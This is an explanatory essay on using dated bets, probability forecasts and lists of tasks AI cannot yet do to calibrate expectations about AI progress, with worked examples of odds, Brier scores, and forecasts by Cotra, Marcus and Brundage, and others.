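# Personal bets on AI milestones as a way to calibrate expectations about AI progress

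## What a bet on an AI milestone consists of

A milestone bet is a dated, checkable prediction, with or without money at stake, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will or will not do a named task. People who follow AI make such bets because vague opinions about its progress are hard to test and easy to misremember. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) noted that no event could refute the claim that AIs "can never reason", whereas a single match could refute the claim that no AI system will ever beat a human at Go. He added that many people with confident views about the future of AI would have been just as confident five years earlier, and completely wrong.

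Suppose Ruth doubts that an AI system could plan her family's holiday unaided, while her friend Omar expects one to manage it soon. Neither has committed to anything specific, so if a system books good flights but picks a hotel that is closed for the season, both can claim to have been right. To turn her doubt into a bet, Ruth has to write down what counts as planning a holiday, the deadline, and how sure she is that no system will do it by then.

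### Three forms

Ruth can keep the prediction to herself as part of a task list, a written record of things AI cannot yet do that she rechecks as new models appear. Nobody else has to agree to her wording, but nobody will notice if she drops an entry. Carlini built a questionnaire that falls between a private list and a bet. It has about thirty questions, is anonymous by default, and comes with a yearly email that reminds respondents of their answers.

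She can also register a probability in public. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, did this in January 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She listed five tasks she thought AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five she thought it probably would not, with about 80% confidence in each forecast. Others answer a shared set of questions, as 421 people did in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Publishing a forecast fixes its wording and probability before the outcome, but no opponent has yet checked the wording for gaps.

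Or she can bet against Omar, who has good reason to look for them. In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and noted sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*. The bet, at 10 to 1, was on whether AI could do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

### The parts of a bet

The terms are five written conditions used to decide who was right: the task, the deadline, the permitted help, the number of attempts and the judge. A wager also includes the odds.

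**Task.** "Plan a holiday" could mean suggesting an itinerary, which chatbots have done for years, or booking and paying for everything. Cotra's party-planning task has a helpful level of detail. The system has to find a time that suits the guests of honour, write the invitation, track replies, and order food and themed decorations for about twenty guests, while staying within a budget and accommodating dietary restrictions.

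Cotra set her deadline at 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December 2026. A date alone doesn't settle whether someone must have done the task by then or whether it only had to be possible. Marcus and Brundage required only that it be possible, so that a task would not count as failed just because nobody had tried it. They gave their judges months, if needed, to decide.

**Permitted help.** An AI model works inside a harness, the software that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The choice of harness alone can decide a bet. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reported that the same model reached 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. About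 five weeks before ARC Prize published its result, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for an older model, after engineers let it retain its earlier reasoning and compact its record of the game. People who had bet on "80% on ARC-AGI-3 by October" without naming a harness would have disagreed about who won.

Money also counts as help. Cotra allows a budget of roughly what a human would charge for the same work. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. For Ruth's holiday, it matters more whether a person may correct the system halfway through or take the phone call when the hotel insists on speaking to a guest.

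**Number of attempts.** A system that succeeds on one try in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, so a bet that AI will do something once is different from a bet that it will do it reliably. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra's early check of her forecasts in August 2026, gives an example. AI agents playing the card game *Slay the Spire 2* had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. A bet on a single win would already have been settled, but Cotra's forecast was about matching a top player's win rate, and the agents were still far from that.

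A bet needs a judge to decide cases that its wording doesn't cover. Marcus and Brundage provide for a panel chosen by mutual agreement. Cotra planned to rely on well-informed friends where a direct test was impractical, and in August she also consulted two AI models. The models gave her different answers about the children's party. She suspected that an agent might manage it if someone put more into the set-up than a child's party would justify, and she marked the forecast "unclear".

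Ruth and Omar bet on whether an AI system on sale to the public will plan and book a week-long trip for at least two out of three families by 31 December 2027. For each family, the system gets a one-page brief, a fixed budget and one attempt. The parents may answer its questions but not correct its work. Ruth's sister, who has no view on AI, will judge.

### From odds to a probability

Omar puts up $30 and Ruth $70, and the winner takes the lot. Omar is staking 30 to win 70. If *p* is the probability that the system succeeds, his average gain is 70*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which comes to zero when *p* is 0.30. In general, whoever stakes A to win B breaks even at

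**A / (A + B)**

and this is the implied probability of the odds. Philosophers know the ratio as the betting quotient, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines as the amount lost if the proposition is false, divided by the total stake. From Ruth's side the sum is 70 / (70 + 30), so she breaks even if the chance of failure is 70%. The two figures add up to one, as they must.

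A bet looks good to both people when their own probabilities lie on either side of the probability implied by the odds. Suppose Omar gives the system a 45% chance of reaching the milestone and Ruth gives it 15%. Based on his estimate, Omar's expected gain is 0.45 × 70 − 0.55 × 30 = $15. Based on hers, Ruth's is 0.85 × 30 − 0.15 × 70 = $15. At least one of them is mistaken, but both are acting reasonably given what they believe.

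The odds a person accepts therefore put only a limit on what that person believes. Omar would have taken the same bet at 35% or at 90%. Brundage put up $20,000 against $2,000, so he breaks even at 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance that AI falls short, so he could gladly accept the bet whether he was 10% or 99% sure, and the published terms include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men also pledged to give their sums to charity whoever wins, so the loser keeps as much money as if he had won but doesn't choose the charity. People take bets for reasons other than their beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives as an objection to inferring credences directly from betting behaviour.

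Some venues fix the odds in advance. Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation, requires equal stakes of at least $200 and a term of at least two years, and the proceeds go to charity, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. Because the stakes are equal, the bet can show only whether each person thinks the milestone is more or less than 50% likely. This is one reason for bettors to record their probabilities as well as their stakes.

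### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If Ruth gives an 80% chance to each of fifty events and forty of them occur, she is well calibrated at 80%. If only twenty-five occur, she is overconfident. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau examined the record of a rain forecaster who was similarly overconfident. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

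Overconfidence can sometimes be detected before the outcome is known. Carlini asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about the share of human entrants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest, Carlini (2025) found that the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the outcome. Any reader could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving the range "between 0% and 100%".

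The Brier score of a set of forecasts is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability that AI does the task | Score if it does | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (Ruth) | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 45% (Omar) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
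| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% will have an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying either 100% or 60% raises the average to 0.20. Brier wrote that forecasters who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them fool nobody but themselves.

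A forecaster can be well calibrated and still score poorly. Brier worked through ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. His original formula adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 and gives twice the figure now in common use. The forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who had forecast a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.42, because they would not have distinguished wet days from dry ones. Someone who gives every AI task on a list the same cautious 50% has the same problem.

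### Why ten forecasts show so little

Suppose Ruth makes ten forecasts at 80%, as Cotra did, and that she is perfectly calibrated and the outcomes are independent. She should expect eight successes, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter around that figure) of √(10 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.3. She will get exactly eight only 30% of the time, all ten 11% of the time, and six or fewer 12% of the time. So neither six successes nor ten would prove that she was overconfident or underconfident. Eight successes would also be weak evidence that she is well calibrated, because a forecaster whose "80%" events happen only 60% of the time will still get eight or more in about one in six sets of ten.

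The standard deviation of the success rate falls from nearly 13 percentage points with ten forecasts to 4 with a hundred. Comparing two people is harder still. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a simulation in which an ideal forecaster who always knew the true probabilities competed with others whose forecasts contained random error. Over fifty questions, a rival whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the ideal forecaster about 24% of the time. Even with a hundred questions and a fairly large gap in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference in fewer than half the runs.

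Unlike those simulated questions, AI milestones are not independent. One strong new model may do five of the tasks on a list in the same month, while in a slow year none would be done. If every pair of Ruth's ten outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation would rise from 1.3 to about 2.4, and even five successes would be unremarkable. Disputed results weaken the evidence further. Besides the party forecast, Cotra found her forecast about a publishable mathematics paper ambiguous, because AI systems had proved new theorems but perhaps could not write them up well enough for a journal.

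### Two aims

A person may make milestone bets to find out when AI will do something, or to find out how good their own expectations are. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives reasons of both kinds for naming milestones in advance: they help to separate real advances from the flood of announcements, and to calibrate expectations of progress. These two purposes call for different approaches. If Ruth wants to know when she can hand over the holiday planning, she should use the best forecast she can find, and one task is enough. If she wants to know how far to trust her own sense of what AI can do, using someone else's forecast ruins the test, so she needs to write down her own probabilities before she looks at anyone else's. She also needs to bet on many varied tasks that will resolve soon, including some she does not care about.

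Confusing the aims leads to bad inferences. Ruth might win her bet with Omar and conclude that she understands AI, when all that happened is that an event with a 30% chance didn't occur. Or she might lose and decide that her judgement is worthless, although someone who gives events a 15% chance should expect about one in seven of them to happen.

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about how to use it. Carlini wants everyone to write down as many falsifiable predictions as they can, so that they can later hold themselves to account. Those who prefer bets think people make more careful claims when they have a stake and an opponent than when they write a private note. Others would rather ask many experts. They can cite a 2016 survey of 352 experts, whose accuracy Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* called "mind-boggling", though a second survey made the essayist less enthusiastic.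 Some distrust milestones altogether, because a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Marcus (2026) makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calling success on ARC-AGI impressive but not proof of artificial general intelligence.

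## The case for keeping a list of tasks AI cannot yet do

People keep lists of tasks AI cannot yet do because they don't trust themselves to remember what they expected. Once an AI system can plan a family holiday, it will be easy for them to believe that they always expected it, or that planning a holiday was never very hard. Both will be harder to believe if they wrote down beforehand that they gave it a 15% chance.

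They also use their lists to decide which news to follow. AI companies release several models a year, each with higher scores on tests that most people have never heard of. Ruth can ignore the scores and check whether a new model can do anything on her list. Advocates say that writing the list also makes people think about abilities that AI lacks altogether, which a graph of recent progress leaves out.

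On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In his eighth review, Brooks (2026) wrote that he did this to hold himself accountable.

### How hindsight distorts

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) gave two examples of experts who misjudged how close their own work was to success. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argues that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the solution is two years off or fifty, and that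 people recognize the early signs only afterwards.

Both examples are famous misses, and Yudkowsky accepts that plenty of people said "fifty years" and were right. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that a forecast can miss without being a mistake. Anyone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even immediately before the roll that succeeds. But a dated list would record the chance of success within a set period, which an average waiting time leaves out. The chance of a 1 in the next two rolls, for example, is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. Someone who writes down 10% for many such events can check later whether about one in ten happened.

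### The panel question

At a conference, Yudkowsky heard a panel of well-known AI researchers agree that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. At first nobody answered. Eventually two of them did, more tentatively than before. One answer was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a language test on which the best recent result was between 50 and 60%.

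Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from any detailed model of how AI would progress. Anything that will stay impossible for ten years will also stay impossible for two, so someone who can rule things out over ten years should have plenty of easier two-year predictions ready.

The argument is sound, but the panellists' silence in front of an audience is weak evidence that they had no such picture. Yudkowsky also mentions another reason for them to be careful. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was present, and anything they named that was not quite impossible might have become his company's next project.

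A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test around 2010 because he thought a machine would need common sense about things like trophies and suitcases to answer correctly.

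The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" works for one sentence of the pair and fails for the other, so on average it scores 50%, the same as guessing. People should score close to 100%. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, they would not allow a pair in which a racecar zoomed past a school bus because it was going so "fast" or so "slow", because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

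*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no system did much better than chance in a 2016 contest, but that one reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 questions in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% that November. Progress between 2016 and 2019 is less clear. Yudkowsky mentions a paper from within weeks of the panel that reported up to 70%, but *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original questions to 2018, at only 57.1%. The 70% score was probably on different questions.

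Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that the prediction had about a year left to run. That deadline passed roughly a year before any system reached 90% on the standard questions, so the panellist was right, though a deadline one year later would probably have made the prediction wrong. Without the original wording, someone who remembers only the breakthrough of 2019 might count this as another expert who underestimated AI. Even with the wording, nobody can calculate a Brier score, because "quite confident" is not a probability. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving the schemas was no substitute for common sense, but that doesn't affect whether the forecast came true.

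The dishwasher answer is harder to score because Yudkowsky doesn't record any terms for it, and unloading plastic plates in a laboratory is much easier for a robot than unloading wine glasses in a stranger's kitchen.

### Bill Gates's biology exam

In mid-2022 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, challenged OpenAI to produce an AI system that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. The system had to answer questions it had not been specifically trained on. Gates (2023) wrote in *The Age of AI Has Begun* that he had expected the challenge to take OpenAI two or three years. In September 2022 the company showed him a model that got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right and also answered six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave it a 5, the highest mark.

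Gates had chosen good terms. The exam already existed, people had agreed for years on how to mark it, and the expert worked for neither side. His estimate of how long it would take was still wrong by a factor of about ten. OpenAI was presumably well advanced with the model when he set the challenge, which he could not see from outside. Yudkowsky argues that forecasters in general have this problem, because breakthroughs depend on what the best-informed people in a field know, and most forecasters know much less.

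Gates had also named his task to a company that could work on it, which the panellists were afraid of doing. A task that a leading laboratory has accepted as a challenge is likely to be done sooner than one kept in a private notebook, so the notebook is a better guide to AI progress on tasks nobody is aiming for.

### When there is no trend to follow

Many forecasters start from what AI can do now and how fast it has been improving. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2025) accepted that this is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks AI can already do to some minimal standard, but argued that this approach leads people to underestimate progress on tasks AI can't do or does very badly, because they expect better versions of what they already have.

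The article gives several examples. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne thought computers would be limited to work that a programmer could spell out in rules. Over the next decade, systems that learn from data went beyond that limit. Other economists then described AI as a technology for making predictions cheaply, just before systems appeared that could write text and generate images. In 2016 the *Harvard Business Review* published a table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do. The table omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which by 2025 were the abilities people talked about most.

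Erdil made the same criticism of an influential estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that language models could affect 20% of work, measured by wages, and that automating 23% of that would be worth the cost, which leaves 4.6% of work. If automation cuts the cost of that work by 15%, its productivity rises by 1/0.85 − 1, or about 17.6%, which raises overall productivity by 4.6% of 17.6%, or roughly 0.8%. Erdil thought the figure was reasonable if AI only became a better version of the language models of the time. Over ten years, though, AI would probably learn to do much of the work that the calculation left out.

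A list of tasks AI cannot yet do at least makes the missing abilities visible. It doesn't show when AI will gain them, because there is no trend to extrapolate for a task on which every system scores zero.

Erdil suggests reasoning from the human brain instead. The brain is proof that, with a good enough learning method, a certain amount of computing and experience is enough for any mental task people can do. AI developers already have comparable amounts of both for most tasks, so the unknown is how much computing they will need to find the method. Erdil took 10⁴⁵ operations as an upper limit, based on how much useful computation was physically possible during evolution, and estimated that developers had so far used up to 10³⁰. If they used a thousand times more by 2030, they would cover three of the remaining fifteen powers of ten. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any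 of the fifteen, they have a 20% chance of success, which Erdil halved to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

Erdil thought 10% was too low for human-level AI by 2030, because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing power. The calculation depends heavily on spreading the probability evenly, which is a way of admitting ignorance. It also doesn't help Ruth, who wants to know about hotel bookings.

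Some later forecasts fit Erdil's argument and suggest that extrapolating trends can underestimate progress even on things AI already does. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that his projections had been too low.

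In January 2026, Cotra also predicted that by December the best AI systems would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress was speeding up. In March, after a new model scored about 12 hours, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already felt "much too conservative" and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. Because both numbers are on record, she will be able to see whether she corrected too little or too much. She doesn't always underestimate progress, since in 2025 she expected more than occurred on almost every benchmark she forecast.

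### Lists from one's own work

In 2024 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, recommended keeping an "impossibility list". People try current AI models on their own work, write down the tasks that the models can almost do, and try those tasks again whenever a new model comes out.

Ruth could do this with her holiday. If today's system produces a good itinerary but gets stuck on the airline's payment page, she could write that down and save her instructions so she can give the next system the same job. She would notice the improvement on the day it arrived, even if no company announced it.

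A list of tasks AI cannot yet do helps its owner notice when a tool has become useful. It is less useful for judging how fast AI is improving in general, because it consists of tasks AI can almost do, which are the ones most likely to be done soon. Unless the list includes dates or probabilities, its owner also can't use it to check whether their expectations were accurate.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by a researcher at Epoch AI, begins by criticizing benchmarks, using OpenAI's GDPval as its example. GDPval consists of 1,320 realistic work tasks, and the researcher estimated that paying experts to do them all once would cost about $700,000. Soon after it came out, AI models matched the experts' results, yet the effects on the economy remained small. The researcher argued that this was because benchmark tasks have to be tidy enough to score quickly and regularly, while most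 real jobs are messy.

The researcher chose three tasks that Epoch's staff had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each in February 2026 trying to get AI to do it, and estimated when AI would succeed on the first try.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by end of 2026 | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters | The site worked, but many of its figures were wrong and some features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
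| Analyse survey data and write an article about it, with two rounds of comments from staff | Readable, but so full of small errors that the researcher would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | One system copied the main text to one site, then made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The test for success was whether the researcher would use the result. This standard is strict and honest, but it makes researchers the judges of their own forecasts, and someone who writes for a living may be hard to please with an AI-written article. The short trials also measured what a busy person would get out of AI on an ordinary day, and a more determined user might have got further with the same models.

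Giving two dated probabilities for each task was a good idea. If AI can do all three by the end of 2026, the researcher will know within a year that the forecasts were too slow, instead of in 2029. The choice of tasks was also useful, because people who guess what AI will do next from what they find easy would have got two of them wrong. Copying the article takes the researcher about two hours of dull work, but the best system failed at it "quite miserably", as Epoch AI put it. The researcher finds writing an article easier than building the website, but expected AI to take longer to learn it.

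The researcher recommends that economists, lawyers, mathematicians and others also list three tasks from their own work that AI cannot yet do. The researcher does not expect to be out of a job when AI can do every task on the researcher's own list. Once AI can do one part of a job, people spend more of their time on the other parts, including some they had not noticed before.

### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

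Cotra's January list on Planned Obsolescence is designed more carefully. It covers five areas, and in each she gave an easier task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%.

In August, Cotra scored all ten tasks in a post on Planned Obsolescence, with help from the AI models Fable and Sol. She loosely calls a task "falsified" there if AI has done it, even where she had predicted that it would. Those tasks are marked "achieved" in the table. She does not appear to have published a later scoring, and the tasks AI had not achieved by August remain open until 31 December.

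| Area | Task | Chance given in January | Cotra's view on 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play *Pokémon*, or a similarly difficult game, as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Achieved. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, and Fable finished *FireRed* in June in about 50 hours |
| Games | Match a top player's win rate at *Slay the Spire 2* | 20% | Not achieved |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
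| Logistics | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Very far from achieved |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with two characters and a fairly coherent plot from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
| Video | Make a film of over ten minutes that she could not easily tell from a festival entry | 20% | Not yet, though she would not be very surprised to see it by December |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel, as good as the worst that sell on the games store Steam | 80% | Probably achieved |
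| Game design | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel clearly better than *Long Live the Queen* | 20% | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Achieved in July, when several systems got full marks |
| Mathematics | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could publish | 20% | Ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |

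The Olympiad was easy to score because it has official marks. For most of the other tasks, Cotra had to decide what counted as evidence. For the wedding, she relied on the lack of news, because people would pay well for an AI wedding planner and she was sure she would have heard about the first one. For the visual novel, the two models' evidence was games on Steam that sellers advertised as almost entirely made by AI. Cotra suspected that people had done more than write a single paragraph, but she thought a good harness could probably meet her conditions, so her "probably achieved" is partly a judgement about what AI could do if somebody tried.

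Listing the short film was nearly a mistake. Fable's first answer was that AI had already made one, and several start-ups seemed to be selling this service. When Cotra asked the models for the best examples, the results were all simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. She also decided that her two film tasks were too similar, since most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film might lie in getting four coherent minutes. If AI achieves both in the same month, she will have learned little more than from one.

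Anyone scoring the list today would have to be especially careful with *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out in an early version in March 2026. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) describes an AI system that wins 62–77% of its runs at the highest difficulty, depending on the character it plays, and 68–80% if it can search ahead in the hardest fights. Human players win only 11–20% of the runs they upload at that level. Among those who have uploaded at least twenty such runs, at most about 5% win four out of five.

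The system doesn't meet Cotra's terms, although its win rate looks like a top player's. She had ruled out training specifically for the game, and its developers trained it on at least 1.3 billion decisions for each character. The general-purpose models she had in mind win up to 35% of runs at the highest difficulty on an earlier version of the game, according to Chen and colleagues. That is much better than the failures she found in August, and better than the typical uploaded run, but well below the best players. She had also ruled out models that learned from guides to the game. If the newest models have learned from any, her terms require a similar game with a later release date.

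The wording of this task has changed as well. The January list, as reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires a win rate comparable to a top player's and allows the AI "some time to learn the game". The version Cotra quoted in August on Planned Obsolescence compares the AI with a top player who has been playing for 50 hours, which is presumably a lower standard. The difference didn't matter in August because the AI agents were too weak, but it might at 35%. List-keepers can avoid the problem by copying the original wording every time they check.

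### What five results can say

If Cotra's 80% was right for each of the easier tasks, and the tasks are independent, the possible results have these probabilities:

| Easier tasks achieved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Five | 33% |
| Four | 41% |
| Three | 20% |
| Two or fewer | 6% |

If 80% was right, all five tasks would succeed about a third of the time, so that result could not show that she had been too cautious. Only two or fewer successes would give her much reason to think that 80% was too high, and this was already unlikely in August, when she had two clear successes and a probable third with more than four months to go. The same figures apply in reverse to the harder tasks, with a 33% chance that AI does none of them, 41% that it does one, and 26% that it does two or more.

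Counting how many of the ten forecasts were right, across both groups, would be misleading. If AI progresses faster than Cotra thought, and by December has done all five easier tasks and two of the harder ones, eight of her ten forecasts would be correct, which looks like perfect calibration at 80%. The number of tasks done is a better clue. She expected five in total, and if her probabilities were right, there was only an 11% chance of seven or more. Including both easier and harder tasks makes this comparison possible, which is a good reason for Ruth to do so.

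In August, Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. At that speed, something she expected to take twelve months would take eight or nine. She presented this as a feeling about all five areas together. Mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, games and game design were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. Ten tasks, several with disputed results, can't support an estimate as narrow as 30–50%, so it is best read as "somewhat faster".

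Her January post had given probabilities for a few extreme outcomes, such as a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research by the end of the year. She later wrote that she should not automatically raise them just because AI had beaten a computer game and solved a maths problem earlier than expected. People whose views she respected had told her in January that her probabilities were probably already somewhat high.

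Cotra also warned that she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easier for AI. The same caution applies to almost every task list. Erdil and the Epoch researcher attribute this to training, because developers can reward a system for succeeding when success is easy to measure, but have much more trouble doing so for good writing or good judgement. Cotra's results fit that explanation, though two tasks in each area is little evidence. AI was furthest ahead in mathematics, where examiners and proof-checking software can check whether an answer is right, and furthest from organizing the wedding, which depends on caterers, photographers and a hundred guests.

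A person who judges AI by how quickly the list of unsolved tasks shrinks will tend to overestimate its progress on tasks too vague to include. Adding more vague tasks would reduce this bias, but it would also give the list-keeper more results to argue about.

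## The case for staking money against someone who disagrees

If a system books Ruth's flights but puts her family in two hotels a mile apart, she can count that as a failure on her private list. But if Omar has bet money on the outcome, he will object. Both can foresee this argument, so they have a reason to agree beforehand on how far apart the rooms may be.

A bet from August 2026 supports the case for wagers. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms, which five people worked out on X in about two days. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted US output per person would grow by at least 15% within a one-year period before the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against them. These stakes imply a 20% probability of such growth.

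The phrase "growth of 15%" turned out to contain a loophole. If output fell by 10% in a recession and then rose by 15%, the country would be only 3.5% richer than before the recession, since 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035. The day after proposing the bet, Moll posted a clause that measures growth from the previous peak. The same day, MacAskill posted a clause that counts only humans as part of the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. Someone writing a private prediction could have left out both clauses without noticing.

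### What a stake can reveal about a belief

A stake is also supposed to show how firmly a person believes something. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant described a man who asserts something as if he could not be wrong, until somebody offers him a bet. He would happily risk one ducat, a gold coin, but when the stake is ten he notices for the first time that he might be mistaken. Kant thought the man's confidence would soon disappear if he imagined staking the happiness of his whole life.

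Merle (2025) argues in *Kant's wager?* that if a firm believer will always bet, refusing a bet shows that someone lacks firm belief, but accepting one doesn't show that they have it. Kant also wrote that he might well bet everything he had that at least one of the visible planets has inhabitants. Merle calls this a gamble rather than a bet, because Kant knew nothing about the matter.

Even the half of the test that works assumes that firm believers are always willing to bet. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey doubted this in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He thought it basically sound to measure a belief by the lowest odds a person will accept, but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, some people enjoy betting while others hate it, and the offer of a bet may itself change the person's opinion. Ramsey's own theory keeps the link between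 belief and action but doesn't require an explicit bet, since anyone who walks to the station is in effect betting that a train will run.

The argument's modern slogan is the title of a 2012 Marginal Revolution post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*. The forecaster Nate Silver, whose model put the odds at between 3 and 4 to 1 in favour of Barack Obama's re-election, had offered a critic a bet, and the public editor of the *New York Times* thought this improper for someone writing under the paper's name. Tabarrok replied that if Silver believed those odds, he should be willing to take either side of the bet, and a coin toss could decide which.

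The coin toss would remove any interest in who won the election, but it is a weaker check on honesty than letting a critic choose the side. Suppose a forecaster announces 80% but privately believes 60%, and he trades slips worth $1 if the event happens. If the toss requires him to buy a slip at 80 cents, he expects to lose 20 cents. If it requires him to sell one, he expects to gain 20 cents. He therefore loses nothing on average by exaggerating. His results only become more erratic, since their variance equals his expected Brier score. A critic will make him buy every time, so he will expect to lose 20 cents on every slip.

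The economist Tyler Cowen worried that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas", and suggested that people's investments are their real bets. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thinks scholars should bet on their views in public. He answered on Econlib that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then won't back down when given good reasons to. He added that an investment portfolio is a bet on a narrow range of questions, all bundled together. That point is fair for AI milestones, since shares in a chip maker may go up whether or not any AI system can book a holiday.

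### Prices that suit both sides

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system will win her a refund from an airline by next summer, and Omar thinks 60%. She could sell him a promise to pay $100 if it does. At a price of $45, Omar expects to gain 0.6 × 100 − 45 = $15, and Ruth expects to gain 45 − 0.3 × 100 = $15. Both expect a profit at any price between $30 and $60.

| Price of the slip | Omar's expected gain (60%) | Ruth's expected gain (30%) |
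|---|---|---|
| $30 | $30 | $0 |
| $35 | $25 | $5 |
| $45 | $15 | $15 |
| $55 | $5 | $25 |
| $60 | $0 | $30 |

The two gains always add up to $30, which is the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the payout. This profit exists only in their estimates, because whatever one of them wins, the other loses. If the price is $45 and the true chance is 50%, Omar gains $5 on average and Ruth loses $5.

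Long Bets requires equal stakes, which rules out many bets that both sides would expect to gain from. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* points out that someone who thinks an event is 60% likely can't bet there against someone who is certain of it, because both would want to bet that it will happen. If the certain person could instead pay the other $80 for a slip worth $100 if the event happens, each would expect to gain $20.

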